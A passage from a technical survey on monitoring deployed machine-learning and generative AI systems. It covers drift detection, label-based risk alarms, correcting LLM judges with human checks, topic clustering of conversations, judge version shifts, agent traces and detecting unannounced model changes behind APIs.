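*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes but the inputs do not. None of its label-free measures changed at all, which was inevitable because they do not use the correct answers. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, proves that under strict concept drift no combination of error predictions made from the inputs can beat chance.

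Garg and colleagues prove more generally that the old labelled data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if further assumptions about the shift determine how the correct answers now depend on the inputs. The flu clinic shows why this matters even for ordinary changes. Only 30% of its patients with a cough and fever have flu, so a model that picks the likelier answer predicts "no flu" for everyone and is right 95% of the time. Now the share of patients with a cough and fever rises from 10% to about 18%. If this is covariate shift, 30% of them still have flu and the model's accuracy is about 93%. If it is label shift, with flu now affecting 20% of patients, accuracy is 80%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the clinic needs to know something about the cause of the shift to choose between the estimates.

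*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who exploit this limit by changing their methods while keeping the overall pattern of inputs the same, so detectors that rely on inputs can't detect the change.

### Risk monitoring with labels

A modest number of fresh labels removes the need for these assumptions. In the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, the operator raises an alarm when

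L(t) > U₀ + ε

U₀ is an upper bound on the original error rate, L(t) is a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and ε is the tolerance. The bounds account for random variation in both samples, so an alarm means that errors have very probably risen by more than the tolerance. The lower bound stays valid however often the operator checks it. The operator can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%, for example, and that limit holds for any kind of shift.

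This caution increases the number of recent labels needed to trigger the alarm. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 labelled reference cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With the same margin, the tax assistant's alarm line would be 10% + 2.5% + 5% = 17.5%. After the change of mix, its error rate is 20%, and an ordinary 95% bound, calculated only once, would need about 700 recent labels to show that this is above the line. After the rule change, the error rate is 18%, and the same bound would need about 16,000. Bounds that allow continuous checking are wider, so they would need even more labels.

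Much of the problem is that the launch data contains only 1,000 labelled reference cases. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to about 0.8 points, and around 800 recent labels would be enough to detect the rule change. Reference cases are usually easier to label than recent ones because there is no hurry.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others within the image. Only the moved digits consistently raised an alarm, though they look the least damaged to a person. The method can also monitor the Brier score or how often a prediction set misses the right answer, among other measures. An operator can replace the tolerance with a fixed floor, such as 80% accuracy. The open-source library MAPIE includes a version of the method.

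### Correcting a judge with a few human checks

An LLM judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues combine a judge with a small number of trusted labels, using a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge finds errors in 12% of 10,000 outputs. People check another 200 and find errors in 15% of them, while the judge finds errors in only 10% of the same 200. The judge missed five points on the checked cases, so the operator adds five points to its overall figure:

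12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%

The estimate is higher than the 15% that people found because the 200 cases were probably a little easier than average. The judge flagged 10% of them, compared with 12% of the 10,000.

If people check a random sample, the corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. A judge with no information about the new tax rule would find a 10% error rate everywhere, while people would find about 18% in the sample. The correction would add the 8-point difference, bringing the estimate to about 18%. The information about the rule's effect comes from the human checks, and the judge can only reduce the noise in the estimate.

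Whether the judge makes the estimate more precise depends on which cases it flags. With 200 human checks alone, the standard error (the typical size of chance errors) is about 2.5 percentage points. In the example, people found 30 errors and the judge flagged 20 cases. If all 20 are among the 30, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If only five are, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the operator would have done better to ignore the judge. The judge flags the same share of cases in both scenarios, so that share is not enough to tell whether the judge is useful.

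Zhang and colleagues therefore give the judge an adjustable weight, η:

estimate = η × 12% + (15% − η × 10%)

Setting η = 1 applies the full correction, and setting η = 0 uses only the human checks. Their software sets η from earlier data, based on how closely the judge's errors have tracked the human ones. It must not set η from the current sample, because that could bias the estimate.

The alarm rule and the limit on false alarms are the same as before, except that the rule uses corrected estimates instead of plain averages. In the tax example, an estimate of 17% is above the 15% line, but its standard error of 1.6 points is too large for the rule to raise an alarm.

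### How much a judge saves

In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from established tests. From step 200 on, they added questions it couldn't answer. Each step included one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model supplied the correct answers for those 15.

The average error rate passed the permitted level at about step 280. Monitoring with labels alone raised the alarm at about step 530, and the combined method raised it at about step 500. The combined method's delay depended considerably on the judge. With GPT-4.1, the strongest judge tested, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay from about 250 steps to 170. With the weakest judge and η fixed at 1, it came at step 528, almost no earlier than with labels alone. Adjusting η brought that forward to step 509.

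In an image task, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone.

These savings are fairly small because a corrected estimate from a small sample, unlike an ordinary error rate, can fall below 0 or above 1. The bounds have to allow for this wider range, which cancels part of the gain. A judge shortens the delay only if it reduces the noise enough to outweigh the effect of the wider range.

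The experiments also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%. Many operators would want a lower limit, which would lengthen the delays for both methods. The questions came from tests with a fixed set of possible answers, so a judge's verdicts on long free text may match human verdicts less closely.

### Alarms without any recent labels

Two related methods are designed to keep the limit on false alarms without fresh labels by adding an assumption. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on old labelled data to predict the size of the deployed model's errors. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it tends to predict higher values for larger errors. The operator flags inputs whose predicted error is above a threshold and raises an alarm if the share of flagged inputs rises too far.

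Suppose the second model flags 5% of the tax assistant's questions at launch, all from self-employed people. The assistant gets four fifths of these wrong, so 4% of all questions are flagged and wrong, and 1% are flagged but right. The method assumes that the share flagged but right never rises. When the share of questions from self-employed people triples, from 20% to 60%, the second model flags 15% of questions. The operator subtracts the original 1% and concludes that at least 14% are flagged and wrong. The true figure is 12%, because the share flagged but right has also tripled, to 3%.

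So the assumption fails even in this simple case, but the effect is small because few of the flagged answers were right to begin with. Amoukou and colleagues choose their thresholds to keep the share of flagged answers that are right below 20%. In most of their tests, this share stayed below 25% after the shift, though it sometimes reached 40%.

In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, their flagging method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with real labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that monitored the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, with models trained in one state and applied to others, the flagging method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error on the census data as harmful, so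 some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs after deployment, to detect when these adjustments are no longer enough and the model should go offline for retraining. The method flags inputs using a stand-in for the error, such as the model's uncertainty, and updates the threshold for flagging over time. According to Zhang and colleagues, it allows the share of wrongly flagged inputs to rise, provided that unflagged errors offset the increase. This is a weaker assumption than Amoukou and colleagues', but an operator can't check it without labels either. In Zhang and colleagues' image task, the method raised no alarm in the time allowed.

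| Method | Recent labels | What the limit on false alarms requires | Can detect the tax rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | A fair sample of labels | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few at each step | A fair sample of labels, with any judge | Yes |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | No rise in the share of inputs wrongly flagged | No |
| Schirmer and colleagues | None | Missed errors offset any such rise | No |

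The assumptions in the last two rows protect against false alarms but not missed alarms. After the rule change, neither method would raise an alarm, and both guarantees would still hold.

### When the change comes late

All four methods use the average error rate since monitoring began, which is slow to reflect a late change. If the tax rule changes a year after launch, the average takes another 20 months to pass 15%, even if every answer is labelled correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose the average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, not brief lapses.

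To get a faster alarm, an operator can start a new test at every observation and act on the first one that raises an alarm, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe. If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time before a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) present a method designed to detect the change itself, with a shorter delay for larger rises in error. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting approach described earlier directly to the system's error rate.

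### Choosing which answers to check

The guarantees for labelled data depend on a fair sample, which a convenient sample rarely is. Suppose a tax adviser checks only employees' questions because they take less time. After the mix changes to 40/60, she finds errors in 5% of the answers she checks, while the true rate is 20%. Using a judge corrects only part of this error. If the judge catches two thirds of all errors and flags no correct answers, it flags 13.3% of answers overall and 3.3% of those she checked. The corrected estimate is 13.3% + (5% − 3.3%) = 15%, which is five points too low. Checking only the answers that users complained about would make the estimate too high.

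The adviser can check different groups at different rates. If she checks self-employed people's questions at three times the rate of employees' questions, each result from the self-employed group should count a third as much in the overall accuracy estimate. Checking that group more is often sensible because it has more errors to find, but the method works only if the operator records the rates and picks questions at random within each group.

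Late labels cause a subtler bias when failures become known sooner than successes. If a one-year loan defaults in its third month, the bank records a failure straight away, but it can record a loan repaid on time as a success only at the end of the year. A bank that looked only at loans with known outcomes would therefore greatly overestimate the default rate. It should compare all the loans issued in one month with all those issued in an earlier month, measuring both groups at the same age and counting loans still running as not yet in default.

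## Monitoring prompts and answers in production generative AI

A self-employed designer asks the tax assistant, "Can I deduct my home office?" The assistant searches a collection of tax guidance, fetches her last return with one software tool, calculates an amount with another, and writes a reply. She then asks again in different words. A record of every step in this exchange is called a trace, and the operator can compare each part of it with the reference period.

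| Step | What the operator logs | What the operator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text, time, language, type of user | Topics, length, embeddings |
| Retrieved documents | Titles, dates, match scores | Age of documents, share of questions with no good match |
| Tool calls | Tool, inputs, result, errors | Error rates, number and order of calls |
| Answer | Text, versions of the model and its instructions | Grades from judges and people, refusals, length |
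| User's reaction | Retries, edits, ratings, complaints | Rates among similar users |

The middle rows matter because operators often can't tell from the answer alone why it is wrong. If the search returns last year's guidance, the assistant can summarise it perfectly and still give the wrong amount. With the trace, the operator can find the problem in the document collection instead of needlessly rewriting the assistant's instructions.

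Collecting a full trace is hard because the search, the tools and the model often run on different machines. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. Each component has to store the same request number with its records so that the operator can reassemble the trace.

### What an embedding distance measures

To compare thousands of prompts, operators usually convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The batch and streaming tests described earlier work on embeddings, but a simpler monitor measures the distance between the average embedding at launch and the average this week.

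That distance reflects both subject and style. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first is 1 for a self-employed person's question and 0 for an employee's. The second is 1 for a long, chatty question and 0 for a terse one. At launch, 20% of questions come from self-employed people and 10% are chatty, so the average embedding is (0.2, 0.1).

| Change | New average | Distance from launch | Accuracy (90% at launch) |
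|---|---|---|---|
| Mix becomes 40/60 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.4 | 80% |
| People start dictating, and 70% of questions are chatty | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.6 | 90% |
| Tax rule changes | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 82% |

The harmless change produces the largest distance. Real embeddings have no separate number for style that an operator could delete, so the operator can instead limit comparisons to questions of similar length and format, or embed a short summary of each question instead of the question itself.

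The style of users' messages changes in practice. In conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, the complexity of users' messages, measured by sentence length, rose about 1.5-fold (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026, *Adopt ≠ Adapt*).

Replacing the embedding model causes a different problem, because an embedding has meaning only in relation to others from the same model. Suppose the old model turns the home-office question into (0.6, 0.8) and the new one turns it into (0.8, −0.6). The usual similarity measure multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. A score of 0 means "unrelated", even though the question is identical.

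After replacing the embedding model, the operator has to run the original reference questions through the new model and set the alarm threshold again, because the new model may place texts closer together or further apart. Both steps require the original text. An operator who kept only the embeddings, perhaps for privacy, must collect a new reference sample and can no longer detect drift that happened before that sample was collected.

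### Grouping conversations by topic

A distance shows that something has changed but not what. Sorting conversations into topics helps with this, though someone has to do it without reading millions of private messages. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, the task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
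2. Software embeds the descriptions and groups them with k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
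5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. The software arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts browse.

Clio embeds a description of the task, which should remove much of the user's style before the comparison. However, a model writes that description, so an update to the model can also look like drift.

Clio identified the correct broad category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy is probably lower on real conversations, which stray from their topic more. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, a pattern not visible in any single conversation.

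Tamkin and colleagues audited a Clio run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups, but they acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are difficult for free-text summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's output. The privacy rules limit what an operator can detect. If the smallest permitted group has 50 conversations, a new problem that affects 30 landlords will not appear.

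To detect drift, the operator should keep the cluster centres from the reference period and count how many new conversations fall nearest to each. Clusters recomputed every week would change even if the conversations didn't. However, fixed centres can hide a new subject, because questions about it are assigned to whichever old cluster is nearest. The operator therefore also needs to count conversations that are far from every centre.

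### How users and uses have changed

The mix of uses can shift by several percentage points within months. In its March *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude conversations from February 2026 with those from November 2025. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The ten most common work tasks fell from 24% to 19% of the total.

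Anthropic gives several causes: students in some countries were on winter break, new sign-ups brought more casual users, and programmers were moving from the website to Claude Code, which sends its requests through a separate channel for software. The comparison therefore mixed a seasonal cycle, a lasting change in users, and a move between products. A monitor that tracks topic shares would have raised the same alarm for each.

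Regular cycles in usage can be larger than lasting changes. In the June edition of the same series, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a difference twice as large as the change between November and February. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on 16 April. A drift monitor for a tax assistant would therefore raise an alarm every April if its reference sample came from May.

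ChatGPT's users and their requests have changed too. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages in OpenAI's sample of 100,000 conversations fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. Requests to make or analyse images and other media reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026.

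A shift in what users ask about can matter even if accuracy stays the same, because an error rate that was acceptable for recipes may not be acceptable for medication. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 138,000 conversations from participants' own histories, from December 2022 to January 2026. Health questions were a third more common with the later model GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and mental health questions were 19% more common.

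It also helps to know whether existing users have changed or new ones have arrived. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users from what was probably their first conversation. Across the whole service, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to write text almost doubled. These overall trends were about three times as large as the trends within individual users, because most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from the early ones. On ChatGPT, however, the share of work-related use fell mainly because habits changed within each cohort of users.

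Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with WildChat, the public collection used for the LENS results on unfamiliar users. WildChat has far more heavy users than Copilot, and its later months contain many identical templates that probably came from software. Operators who use it as a reference sample for an ordinary consumer service would start with the wrong baseline.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

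Prompts show what people ask but not how well the system answers. The most direct way to check the system is to send it the same questions every night and compare its answers with stored correct ones. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in accuracy suggests a change in the model, its instructions, the documents or the tools.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one run is a poor basis for comparison. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend repeating each prompt many times, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and comparing the shares. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

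D = ½ Σ |old share − new share|

Suppose the operator asks the home-office question 100 times at launch and 100 times now. At launch, 90 answers are yes and 10 are no. Now 70 are yes, 20 are no and 10 are refusals. The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20, so a fifth of the answers have moved to another category. Two batches of 100 answers from the unchanged system would typically differ by about 0.03.

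Repeating every question is expensive. Running 200 questions 20 times each takes 4,000 calls a night. The operator must then group the answers, and errors in the grouping can look like change. An operator can save money by repeating only the questions where mistakes would do the most harm.

A fixed test set also becomes outdated. It does not measure performance on questions that users began asking after launch, and after the tax rule changes, it counts the old answer as correct until someone updates the key. The operator can add recent questions but should report their score separately from that of the original set, because adding harder questions can otherwise look like a decline in performance.

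### Grading live answers with a language model

Live answers have no reference answer to compare them with, so operators often have an LLM judge grade them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the tax assistant, the rubric might cover whether the answer uses this year's figures, follows from the retrieved document, and requests missing facts. The judge needs the document as well as the answer. Otherwise, it has to rely on what it learned about tax law in training.

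*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that judges have consistent biases. A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. It may also prefer longer or more fluent answers, and answers from its own family of models. Choosing a more capable judge doesn't remove these biases.

A constant bias in the judge would do little harm to a monitor that tracks only changes in scores, but the bias can affect scores differently when the answers change. If an update makes the tax assistant wordier, a judge biased toward long answers will give it higher scores even though the advice is no better. Switching the assistant to a model from the judge's family could have the same effect.

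How accurate judges are depends on what they have to decide. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label conversations. They based their prompts for labelling the subject and purpose of a conversation on earlier work, in which GPT-4 agreed fairly well with people. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for subject and 0.57 for purpose. Kappa is agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

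Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer passes. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so an 82% agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse at judging whether the user's task was completed. On a test sample that deliberately included many of the rarer labels, it agreed with one annotator on 52% of conversations (κ = 0.29) and with the other on 39% (κ = 0.12). The two annotators agreed with each other on only 62% (κ = 0.25). Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the model's agreement with the annotators would be higher on typical conversations, at 72% and 81%, mostly because it labels most of them complete.

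In many WildChat conversations that the model had marked incomplete, the user had no clear task and had typed only something like "Hi". The model's labels therefore partly reflected how concrete the request was. On a tax service, an increase in curious newcomers could lower the "completion rate" with no change in the quality of the answers.

The statistical correction described earlier can remove a judge's average error if people grade a fresh random sample, but it can't resolve disagreement about what "complete" means. When annotators agree as little as these two did, the operator should first rewrite the criteria until people can apply them consistently.

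### When the judge itself is updated

An LLM judge is usually a model supplied by an outside provider, so it can change too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt.

| Update | Change in average score | Turnover in the top 30% |
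|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | up 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | down 0.11, possibly no change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | up 0.45 | 59% |

The changes had no common direction. The average also hid the worst failure, because the new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its 59% turnover is not far from the 70% that random selection would produce. For the other two, some of the turnover is ordinary variation between runs.

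Someone spot-checking the new Mistral judge could easily have missed this, because the judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version had. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. On code reviews the scores didn't collapse, which shows that a judge can work on one task and fail on another.

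Zhang and Yang choose the repair according to how the new judge's scores differ from the old judge's. If all scores have moved together, the operator can convert old scores to the new scale. If the ranking has changed, no conversion will work and the new judge has to rescore the reference sample. If nearly everything gets the same score, the operator should not use the new judge for that task. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on known good and bad examples are enough to tell which case applies. They set the diagnostic thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the same thresholds gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models.

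That audit works when the operator knows about the update. If a provider changes the judge without notice, a falling score could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people graded before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current judge grades one of these answers again, and a betting monitor like the one described earlier tracks the gap between the judge's grade and the human grade. The anchor answers never change, so a worse product can't affect that gap.

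Li tested this on streams of 1,200 graded items, in which the judge changed after item 300 from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to its Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge raised most scores by only 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one check for every five items, the monitor detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

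A judge that has become harsher is harder to diagnose, because it also sets off the alarm for a worse product. Li's rule therefore waits before attributing the alarm to the product, to give the anchors time to react. With a wait of 300 items, it correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but the rule reports only the change in the judge, so the operator has to check the product again after replacing or recalibrating the judge.

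Li also tried what the paper calls the industry default, a significance test on a rolling window, repeated at every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers where nothing had changed. A high rate is expected because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### When the judge meets unfamiliar cases

A model used to score chatbot conversations can become less accurate even when the model itself does not change. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift, and tested it on German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. People had scored the conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, had the task of matching the average human score over a stream of 500 turns. The mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

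Software rewrote the judge's prompt at set points in the stream, using the human scores collected so far. The table shows the judge's average error for one type of stream, in points on the five-point scale. The figures for the original prompt are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge's prompt | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
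| Original, never rewritten | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Rubric rewritten repeatedly | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Instructions and examples rewritten | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Before the change, the rewritten rubric had less than half the error of the original prompt, but just after the change it did slightly worse. This is probably because the rubric had been fitted too closely to the early cases, though Kleinkop and colleagues didn't establish the cause. An operator who tunes a judge every month on the previous month's disagreements also risks overfitting it.

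When the software rewrote the rubric as soon as the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, the error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when it followed a fixed schedule. But the software received a human score for every turn immediately, and an operator with that many human scores would have little need for a judge.

Improving the assistant can also make the judge less reliable. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained specially for grading had trouble with answers from newer, stronger models. After an upgrade to the assistant, a change in scores may therefore come mostly from the judge's errors.

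An anchor set cannot reveal that a judge is failing on new answers, because the judge still grades the old anchors as well as before. Only human grades on recent answers can reveal this. An operator who relies on a judge therefore needs the anchors to detect changes in the judge and recent human grades to detect changes in the answers it receives.

### Retries, edits and complaints

Users' reactions are easy to log but hard to interpret. A user may ask again because the answer was wrong, or because it was useful and they want more detail. They may copy an answer because it is good, or because they wrongly trust it. Asking users directly is not much better. An expert at Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that users ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

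A change in who is using the service can also move these signals. Suppose experienced users retry 10% of their questions and newcomers 20%. If newcomers go from 20% to 60% of the traffic, the overall retry rate rises from 12% to 16%, although neither group behaves differently. Such gaps between groups exist. Anthropic's March report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often on the same kinds of task. (Claude itself judged what counted as success.)

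Comparing each user with their own past behavior avoids most of this problem. The Copilot results suggest this should work well, since individual habits barely changed over six months. If regular users suddenly start retrying twice as often, the system is a more likely cause than the users. The comparison misses people who were annoyed enough to quit, so the operator should also count departures.

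None of these signals measures accuracy, so they are best used to show people where to look for faults, alongside a graded random sample that provides the error rate.

### Long agent tasks

An agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one based on the last. Suppose the tax assistant becomes an agent that prepares a whole return by collecting documents, picking the forms, filling them in and checking the totals. If a change to the search tool makes the agent pick the wrong form at step 3, every later step will differ from the reference traces, even if the agent completes each one correctly for that form.

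Small changes in reliability also compound over the steps of a task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. A one-point drop that would be hard to detect in any single step therefore lowers the overall success rate by 15 points. The overall rate falls less for agents that notice and correct their own mistakes.

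The operator can start by grading the finished return, which shows whether the change did harm. To find the cause, the operator replays old tasks and looks for the first step that differs. It is more exact to test each step separately, by giving the agent the recorded history up to that point and comparing its next action with the recorded one. If only step 3 differs in this test, the later differences in the replay were consequences of step 3.

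Agents also disrupt measurements designed for chatbots. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and Anthropic labelled each as a separate task in its usage analysis. Coding therefore spread over more task categories as it grew. By June, Anthropic had changed its methods because chat transcripts no longer captured how people were using AI. Anyone comparing figures from before and after such a change has to rule out the new method as the cause of any difference, as with a new embedding model.

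Users also react less often to agents. The same June report found that producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat but only one human prompt in a Claude Code session. A session with one prompt has no retries to count, so the operator learns of a bad result only if the user complains or somebody grades it.

### The state of practice in 2026

Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026, is still the broadest account of what operators find difficult. About 200 outside experts took part in its workshops in April and May 2025, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Besides the difficulty of detecting drift and the lack of correct answers to check outputs against, participants described a lack of trusted guidelines, measures that differ from one use to the next, and the cost of monitoring long agent tasks. This last problem has probably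 become worse, since the workshops took place before much of the recent growth in agents.

Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors, meaning how people understand and use a system, may be underexplored. The subject made up a larger share of participants' comments than of the topics in the 87 papers reviewed, and its list of unsolved problems was longer than those for other kinds of monitoring. This evidence is tentative because counts of comments depend on who attended. But it is consistent with the evidence on usage analysis, which can show that someone asked about a home office but not whether she believed the answer.

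Operators have little help from formal rules so far. In 2026, SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in finance, note that it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Outside scrutiny is also limited. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, but Anthropic collected the data.

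AI companies face the same shortage of human attention when their own employees use agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring the pipelines, so people see most of what the agents write only as a summary or an alert, or not at all.

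## Detecting changes to the model behind an interface

An operator who rents a model sees only its inputs and outputs. If the tax assistant's answers change while its questions, documents and instructions stay the same, the provider has probably changed something, and the operator may have to discover this by testing. Rerunning a fixed test set can show a drop in quality, but doing so every hour is expensive and can miss small changes. Cheaper tests look for any change in how the model responds.

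### What a provider can change

Software reaches a rented model through an endpoint, an address at which one provider serves one named model. The provider can change what comes back in several ways:

- It can replace the model with a newer version under the same name.
- It can compress the model to save money, usually by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits.
- It can alter the hidden instructions that the model receives before the customer's own text.
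- It can send some requests to a different model, or to a server with different settings.
- It can change its hardware or software, or introduce a fault, without touching the model.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three 2025 incidents in which users of Grok, the chatbot on X, got a version with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

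An unchanged model can give different answers to identical requests, even at the least random setting. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number in each batch slightly affects how it rounds its calculations. A test has to distinguish this variation from a real change to the model.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

In the best-known early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models the same questions. GPT-4's results changed a lot in three months:

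| GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered opinion questions | 98% | 22% |

Ordinary randomness doesn't explain such shifts. GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions differed 27% of the time between the two versions, but only 3% to 7% of the time between two runs of the same version.

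*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, argues that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become worse, but the code results support the critique. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as delivered, but more of the code itself was correct than before.

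Chen and colleagues at first tested the March and June versions only on prime numbers. The critique added 500 composite numbers with no small factors and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites.

The 84% and 51% come from Chen and colleagues' revised paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version beat the 50% it would have scored by always answering "prime". But about two thirds of the composites, which are random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that checked only the last digit, and answered "prime" unless the number was divisible by 2 or 5, would also score about 84%. The March result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test for primes.

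Part of the drop came from the June version ignoring an instruction to think step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When the prompt left out the instruction, the March version scored only 60%.

The change can still harm customers, because a program that expects bare code breaks when the formatting marks appear, however good the code is.

### Comparing samples of answers

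Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for changes that nobody has announced:

1. The operator picks about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used snippets of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue them.
2. The operator collects about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference, and ten from the endpoint. The reference can be a copy of the model on the operator's own computer, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.
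3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It uses these counts as the similarity score in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance described earlier for comparing batches of inputs.
5. It repeats the calculation on samples that both come from the reference, or on shuffled answers, to see how large the distance gets by chance.

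Suppose two old answers share 30 of 50 tokens on average, as do two new answers, but an old and a new answer share only 24. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

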